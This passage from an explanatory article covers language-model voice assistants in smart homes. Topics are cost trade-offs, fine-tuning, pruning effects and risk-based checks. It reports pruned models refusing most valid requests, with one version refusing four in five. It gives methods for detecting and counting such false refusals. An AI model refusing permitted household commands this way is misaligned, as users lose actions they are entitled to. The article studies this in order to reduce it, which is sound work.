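Kasnesis and colleagues then tried three arrangements in a live installation, where a person judged the results of 46 requests. With Sonnet 5 used for everything, 40 requests succeeded and the cost was $2.47. With Sonnet 5 used only to plan automations and write code, 39 succeeded and the cost was $0.70. With every call run locally, 36 succeeded and there was no charge per call. For direct commands and refusals, switching from Sonnet 5 to local models resulted in one fewer success out of 26 cases.

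#### Training a small model for the job

A 4-billion-parameter model can be accurate if it is trained for the task, so Qwen3.5 4B's score of 50.9% doesn't mean that models of its size are too small. After Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 50,000 examples based on Xiaomi's user logs, its accuracy on 9,000 real requests rose from 34.1% to 94.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, scored 74.6%.

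Xiaomi now uses the trained model for all of this traffic in its app, about 1.7 million page views a day. The model runs on four RTX 4090 graphics cards and answers in 0.173 seconds on average. It is fast partly because its prompts average 353 tokens, about an eightieth as long as those in Wactorz. Han and colleagues don't give separate results for impossible requests, so a verifier would still be needed.

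#### Removing parts of a model

Another way to get a small model is to prune a larger one, which means removing layers, channels or other parts and retraining the rest. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a September 2026 study from Amazon's Alexa team, tests this on four Qwen models and more than 19,500 requests.

Pruning 10% of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, lowered accuracy by less than 0.6 points in seven of the eight combinations of model and method. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is divided into many "experts" and uses only a few at a time, could be pruned much further. Removing 70% of its experts cut it from 35 to about 12.5 billion parameters and changed its accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.37 points.

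Heavy pruning of dense models damaged grounding first. At 50% pruning, the models still tended to identify the right operation and setting but were more likely to get the device or the value wrong. The study attributes this to repetition in the training data, where the same few operations appear throughout but the right device depends on the home.

Qwen3-4B also began to refuse almost everything:

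| Version of Qwen3-4B | Possible requests refused | Impossible requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Half removed, by layers (Angular) | 56.2% | 86.8% |
| Half removed, by channels (FLAP) | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The unpruned model refused 7.7% of the requests the home could carry out, while the FLAP-pruned version refused four out of five. A developer who tested only impossible requests would choose the FLAP version. A verifier can't correct these mistaken refusals, because a refusal contains no command to check.

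Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. As the researchers removed more experts from the 35-billion-parameter model, 14.1% of its HomeBench answers switched between right and wrong at least once, as did 33.7% of its answers to mixed instructions. After pruning a model, a developer should retest the commands for locks and ovens individually, even if the overall score hasn't changed.

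### Choosing checks by risk

The right checks depend on what happens if the system acts wrongly and what happens if it wrongly refuses. These can differ for two operations of the same device:

| Operation | If the system acts wrongly | If it wrongly refuses | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch or dim a light | Someone corrects it in seconds | Someone repeats the request or uses the switch | Verifier only |
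| Set the thermostat | The room is too hot or cold for hours | The room stays as it is | Verifier, comparison with any number in the request, and a spoken reply that names the room and temperature |
| Lock the front door | Someone may have to unlock it | The door may stay open to anyone all night | Verifier with a tolerant parser, a reading of the lock afterwards, and an alert if it is still unlocked |
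| Unlock the front door | A stranger may get in | Someone waits or uses a key | Verifier, permission check, fresh reading of the state, and confirmation |
| Turn on the oven | Fire | Dinner is late | The same as for unlocking |

A developer can choose the checks in five steps:

1. Put the rule-based verifier in front of every command, since it costs almost nothing to run.
2. List the operations and estimate w for each, meaning how many failed valid requests would be as bad as one wrong action.
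3. Before adding a check that uses a language model, measure its effect on possible and impossible requests for that operation, and work out the break-even point.
4. For low-risk operations, first run the new check without letting it block anything, and record what it would have refused. For locks and ovens, use a test installation instead.
5. Switch the check on only where it passes. For other operations, try replacing its refusals with a question.

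For lights, this will often rule out a model-based screen. For unlocking a door, w may be 100 or more, so a screen with DS-IA's scores would be worth using even if only one request in 400 were invalid. The screen would still make some valid requests fail, and asking the user to confirm on a phone might prevent the same harm with fewer failures.

### Monitoring false refusals

False refusals are easy to overlook in use because nothing happens. For each refusal, the system should store the user's words, the snapshot of the environment, the proposed command if there was one, and the check that rejected it.

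The words matter because the error may come from speech recognition. A user posted a Home Assistant log from July 2026 in the forum thread *Voice Assistant, STT recognition, what else can I do?*. The software had transcribed a request as "Turn on the network close it like", and the assistant replied that it knew of no device called "network close it like". The lookup correctly found no match for those words, so making it less strict would not have helped.

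Three signs suggest that a refusal was wrong:

- The registry contains a device that matches the request.
- The person repeats the request in other words and it succeeds.
- Within a minute or so, someone does the same thing by hand or in the app.

If people keep using a name that the registry lacks, the developer can add it as an alias, as Home Assistant recommends.

A developer who relies on user behaviour alone will miss many errors. During a one-week trial, Xiaomi's customers manually corrected 4.16% of the actions chosen by its older rule-based system and 2.59% of those chosen by the new model. But when experts reviewed 570 complex sessions for each system, they judged the older one right 47.1% of the time and the new one 78.3%. The reviewers had chosen harder requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people leave many mistakes uncorrected.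 The developer should therefore also review a random sample of refusals by hand, with the household's consent.

The count should be separate for each operation, because thousands of successful light commands can hide a lock that fails half the time. Here too, ruling out a false refusal rate above 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure. A household that gives ten commands a day reaches 300 in a month, but if only two of those ten are for the front door, reaching 300 for the door takes five months. For rare and risky operations, a prepared set of test requests produces a result sooner.

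The developer can then apply the break-even rule to these counts. A check is worth keeping for an operation as long as the number of wrong actions it prevents, multiplied by w, exceeds the number of false refusals it causes. The developer should repeat the count whenever the model, the prompt or the registry changes, since any of them can affect the result.
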